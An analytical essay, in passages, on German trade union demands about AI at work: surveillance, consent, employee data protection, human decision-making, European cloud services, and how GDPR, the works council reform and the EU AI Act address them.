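He hopes AI will take over routine tasks and leave people with more demanding work. This is close to Bsirske's rule of thumb about thinking machines, but leaves out the money and the free time.

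Researchers disagree about whether jobs will improve in this way. Dittmar and colleagues cite the sociologist Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, who describes a range of possible outcomes. At one end, the general level of skill rises, as Werneke hopes. At the other, mid-level jobs lose importance while highly skilled and low-skilled work both grow, and some of the work becomes more standardised and easier to monitor. In a bank, for example, the remaining advisers might get more interesting cases while other staff spend the day checking the software's output.

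More demanding work is also not automatically better paid. Dittmar and colleagues mention new rules on pay grades as one possible response to changed tasks. Without such rules, an employer can ask for more skill at the old wage. More demanding work is not necessarily more pleasant either. Routine tasks can be dull, but they give people a rest between difficult ones. In the DGB survey that Bsirske cited, German employees already rated the intensity of their work as poorly as their income. If AI leaves only the hard parts of a job, eight hours of it will be more tiring. Werneke could have used this to argue for a shorter day, and the argument would hold even if productivity barely grew.

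ver.di under Werneke continues to treat the design of work as the way to make AI useful to employees. In November 2026 it published ten principles with a research institute in Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), which aim to combine AI's potential for innovation with employees' interests. In pay bargaining, though, AI and working time have already come up together. When the private banks refused in October 2026 to negotiate over protection from AI, they refused to negotiate over time off as well.

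## What do they want the law to require?

A union can still ask parliament for a law when employers refuse to negotiate, as the private banks did. In a speech in June 2015, Bsirske set out six lines of action. He listed surveillance first, before productivity gains and working time. Werneke asked for less in November 2026. He wanted people to keep making the essential decisions and Europe to have its own AI and cloud services.

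### Surveillance at work

Bsirske cited an employer who had warned a worker for being inactive twice within five minutes. He did not name the employer, but he linked the case to scanners like Amazon's, which can send the employer data on a worker's performance and conduct. Mobile recording devices in nursing likewise save paperwork but expose nurses to monitoring. In the text ver.di printed, Bsirske says this drawback accompanies technology wherever it makes work easier or more efficient.

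Bsirske thought combining such data was the greater danger. Employers could value each worker's contribution, rank workers and predict their performance, which he expected to erode solidarity. He quoted a former chief technologist of IBM, who had told a Bundestag commission that measurable work puts managers and staff under a new kind of psychological pressure, because they are always supposed to feel guilty about their performance. Bsirske also worried that data from fitness trackers might one day help a company choose whom to dismiss. The federal data protection commissioner wanted to ban employers from monitoring health in this way. Andrea Nahles, whose ministry issued a joint declaration with ver.di that same day, saw no great problem.

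Later surveys suggest the worry was justified. In ver.di's 2025 survey of information and communications technology, 52.6% of respondents said intelligent systems had increased the monitoring of their work, and only 5% had any substantial influence over how AI was introduced in their workplace, according to the DGB. Works councils in IG Metall's industries reported more outside control and surveillance in 32% of companies. Both unions surveyed their own constituencies, however, and "more monitoring" can mean anything from keeping log files to issuing warning letters.

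### Why consent is not enough

Data protection usually works through consent. A company says what it wants the data for, and the person agrees or refuses. Bsirske argued that this fails once companies make their money from reusing data, because nobody has thought of most later uses when the data are collected. Consent is then either too restrictive, since the company would have to ask everyone again, or too weak to protect anyone. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, since somebody with enough other data can still identify the people.

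Consent is even weaker at work. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, points out in the foundation's *Wie KI die Arbeitswelt verändert* (2025) that employees are partly at the mercy of the employment relationship and have less choice over the systems they use than in private life. Bsirske similarly said of "voluntary" agreements that when colleagues disclose their data, anyone who holds back comes under pressure to conform.

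He therefore wanted to move the burden to the companies that use the data. They would have to formally assess every new purpose, including its effects on the people concerned. A company that did this carelessly would be legally liable, and the authorities could order improvements, impose fines or possibly prosecute. He also wanted maximum storage periods, which might depend on how risky the data are, and techniques that blur data to make them harder to link to a person.

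If a warehouse collected scanner data to find lost parcels and later wanted to use the data to rank its workers by speed, Bsirske's rule would require it to first assess how the ranking would affect them. If it also had to delete the data after four weeks, it could not build a year-long profile of anyone.

Bsirske trusts the companies to assess their own plans because they know better than anyone what they intend to do. But they also have the strongest interest in finding those plans harmless. The scheme therefore depends on having the assessments checked by an authority with enough staff or a works council that gets to read them, and Bsirske did not say who would do this.

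The assessment rule would make it easier for a company to reuse data once it has done the assessment. This is in tension with two older principles that Bsirske defended later in the speech, that companies should collect as little data as possible and use it only for the original purpose. He could reconcile the two positions by applying the flexible rule to customers and a strict one to employees, and his demands for the workplace were stricter.

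### Bans, rest and a say

Bsirske wanted a separate employee data protection law that would generally prohibit targeted observation of employees, at work and in their private surroundings. It would bar employers from accessing personal data generated when staff use modern communications, limit what employers may ask, and stop them from compiling profiles from the internet to justify their decisions. The demand was already old by then. At ver.di's first digitalization conference, in September 2014, a Berlin bus driver whose employer constantly tracked the vehicles had asked what had become of the law the government had announced.

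In a chapter they wrote together, Bsirske and Monika Brandl adopted the DGB's demand that the Working Time Act include a right to log off and not respond. They thought this would protect employees from late calls from the boss and also help them plan family life, because they would know when they were free. German law already requires eleven hours of rest between working days, but an employee who ignores a message at ten in the evening may still fear the consequences. An explicit right would at least establish that the employee had done nothing wrong. It would be harder to enforce when people keep working out of ambition or because they have more work than anyone could finish by five.

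Co-determination was supposed to make these protections work in practice. The Works Constitution Act has long given works councils a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so a council could insist that scanner data never lead to a warning. This right is strong where a council exists, but it doesn't cover systems that change or eliminate jobs without monitoring anyone.

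### Which decisions should people keep?

Bsirske said that robots should not do everything they could do, and that people must not hand over every decision an algorithm could in theory make. His examples were nurseries and care, because they depend on attention and empathy. To show what he feared, he imagined a care home where regulations set the care for one group of residents at 80% robot and 20% nurse.

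Brandl and Bsirske welcome robots that take over heavy physical work in care, and a nurse who no longer has to lift patients might have more time to talk to them. But a nursing home can also use a lifting robot to employ fewer nurses. A required minimum number of nurses per resident would prevent this, while a ban on certain machines would not.

He set two conditions for automated decisions. People must be able to follow which assumptions and data went into a result and how the technology works, and they must always be able to intervene. Both conditions are hard to meet. His example of automated decisions was the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index plunged within minutes as computers traded with each other. A trader with the right to intervene would have been too slow, so in such cases somebody has to build in a safeguard beforehand.

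The first condition has become more demanding since 2015. Klengel cites the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, who holds that nobody can trace how today's learning systems arrive at a particular answer. If she is right, Bsirske's condition, taken literally, would rule out much of the AI now in use. Zweig herself concludes more narrowly that AI is suitable where people can check the answer, as with a fact or a settled legal question, but unsuitable where experts may disagree and someone has to give reasons. Klengel puts hiring in the second group and thinks AI should perhaps not even prepare personnel decisions.

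Werneke's demand is similar but less definite. According to Unternehmen-Heute's report of his interview, he called for *Richtlinien* under which a human always makes the essential decisions, for example in personnel matters. The German word can mean guidelines or EU directives, and he did not say which he meant or whether he would accept non-binding rules.

He also left open what counts as making a decision. If software ranks 200 applicants and a manager reads only the top ten files, the software has rejected 190 people, even though a person makes the final choice. Klengel's version would cover the ranking, but Werneke's might not. In IG Metall's survey, 18% of the companies already use AI to help select applicants.

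Responsibility is a better argument for Werneke's rule than fairness. An employee can question a manager, and a labour court can summon one, but neither can do much with a score that nobody in the company can explain. On fairness, an employer could rightly object that managers have prejudices too and sometimes make up their reasons afterwards. A well-tested system might treat applicants more evenly than a tired manager does.

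### European AI and cloud services

Werneke also wants Europe to be technologically independent. Marks quotes him as saying that it needs cloud services to which neither the American nor the Chinese government has access. He considered European AI development important for the same reason. Keeping the servers in Europe would not be enough if an American company ran them, because a US law of 2018 can oblige American providers to hand over data that they store abroad.

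The EU was moving in this direction, though not as far. In the same month, Euronews' *EU-Abgeordnete planen Cloud-Gesetz* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were planning a law to make Europe less dependent on American cloud providers. But Ströbele Romero's *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026) reported that the plans for "sovereign" clouds did not rule out US companies, and that the European Commission was now concentrating on the use of AI in industry instead of developing highly capable models of its own. In calling for European AI, Werneke therefore asked for more than the Commission was planning, and he did not say who should pay for it.

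Employees have some interest in this, since personnel data are increasingly stored in the cloud. But an employer can monitor staff just as well with a European provider as with an American one. The joint declaration of 2015 also used "digital sovereignty" to mean that employees have enough rights and confidence to help shape their own work, and a European cloud gives them neither.

### What became law

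The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gave Bsirske part of what he wanted on data. Companies must assess the consequences before they process data in ways likely to put people at high risk, and they face heavy fines for violations. This falls short of an assessment for every new purpose, and consent remains one of the legal grounds for using data. The regulation also lets countries make more specific rules for employment, which Bsirske had feared the EU would prevent.

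Germany has made little use of that freedom. The labour and interior ministries drafted an employee data act in October 2024, but the coalition collapsed the following month, before the draft reached parliament. In August 2026, Germany still had no special employment-law rules on the use of AI, according to the management guide *KI-Nutzung am Arbeitsplatz und was Sie arbeitsrechtlich beachten müssen*.

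The clauses on AI in the works council reform of 2021 are a partial exception. A works council that has to assess an AI system no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert. The employer must inform the council about planned AI in good time, and the council keeps its say over selection criteria when AI draws them up. In slides on the website of Gelbe Hand, a union-backed association against racism, ver.di objected that the reform had merely made it easier to call in experts, and it wanted a binding right to take part in the whole process. The objection understates the reform but has substance. An expert can tell a council what is wrong with a system, but the council may still have no power to change it. A learning system may also behave differently a year after the council approved it.

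Since then, the DGB has proposed a traffic-light system for grading AI applications, so that councils and managers spend their time on the risky ones. It also wants councils to have their own AI infrastructure. It points to good examples at IBM, Bosch, Telekom and the city of Stuttgart, but concedes that they work because those employers chose to cooperate. In a survey of about 10,000 employees by IGBCE, the union for mining, chemicals and energy, only a third said their company had a works agreement on AI. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) provides a procedure and model wording for councils that want one.

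European law already contains much of what Werneke asked for on automated decisions. With some exceptions, the data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have serious consequences for them. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover the 190 rejected job applicants.

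The EU's AI Act adds duties for employers. With some exceptions, it classes software as high-risk if it is used to select applicants, decide on promotions and dismissals, or monitor performance. Employers who use such software must have competent people oversee it and must tell the affected staff and their representatives before introducing it. The act also bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would probably cover the mood-reading software discussed at ver.di's 2019 congress. The act allows member states to protect workers better, and the DGB wants Germany to use this freedom to extend co-determination.

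The timetable is less favourable to employees. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told clients in February that most other rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026. But the European Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, with those on employment applying by December 2027 at the latest. The delay would give employers up to sixteen more months to meet the duties that come closest to Werneke's demand.

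German constitutional law may restrict AI monitoring more than either regulation does. Wolfgang Däubler, a labour lawyer who advises works councils, argues in the same Böckler discussion that a Federal Constitutional Court ruling allows AI-supported monitoring only in absolutely exceptional situations, to protect something as important as life or health. He says the ruling is not yet well known in labour law. If he means the court's 2023 judgment on police software, that judgment concerned state powers, and labour courts would still have to extend its reasoning to private employers.

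### Does regulation hold digitalization back?

The BDA opposed more regulation of digitalization and wanted more flexible data protection rules. There is evidence that rules slow companies down. *Jede siebte Firma lässt Arbeitszeugnisse von KI verfassen* (2026) reported in August that AI was gradually spreading in personnel departments, where one company in seven uses it to write employment references, but that worries about data protection and EU regulation were slowing its spread.

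This is a drawback for an employer, but Werneke would see it as the rule's intended effect, since he wants people to stay in charge of personnel decisions. The employers' argument is stronger when a company postpones uses that threaten nobody's rights, such as software that plans delivery routes, because it can't tell which rules apply.

ver.di's Lothar Schröder replied with history in the foreword to the 2015 volume. The first machine age brought most workers misery, and it took decades of struggle to contain the damage. He thought it absurd to digitalize first and make work humane afterwards. The union has since added an economic argument: its paper with Fraunhofer IAO presents employee participation as a way to strengthen innovation.

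To support this, the DGB cites the ifo institute, which it calls close to business. The institute found that three years after automating, companies with works councils pay 10% more and are 30% more productive than companies without them. This makes it hard to argue that co-determination ruins companies, but it does not prove that the councils cause the difference, because they are more common in large firms, which tend to be more productive anyway. The finding also concerns robots in production and may not apply to a chatbot in an insurance office.

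Employers also have reason to want clearer law. Klengel says that applying general data protection principles to AI is largely a matter of interpretation, which the courts ultimately decide. A company may have to wait years to find out whether it is allowed to rank its staff using scanner data. A detailed employee data protection law could settle the question as soon as it took effect, even if it prohibited the practice.
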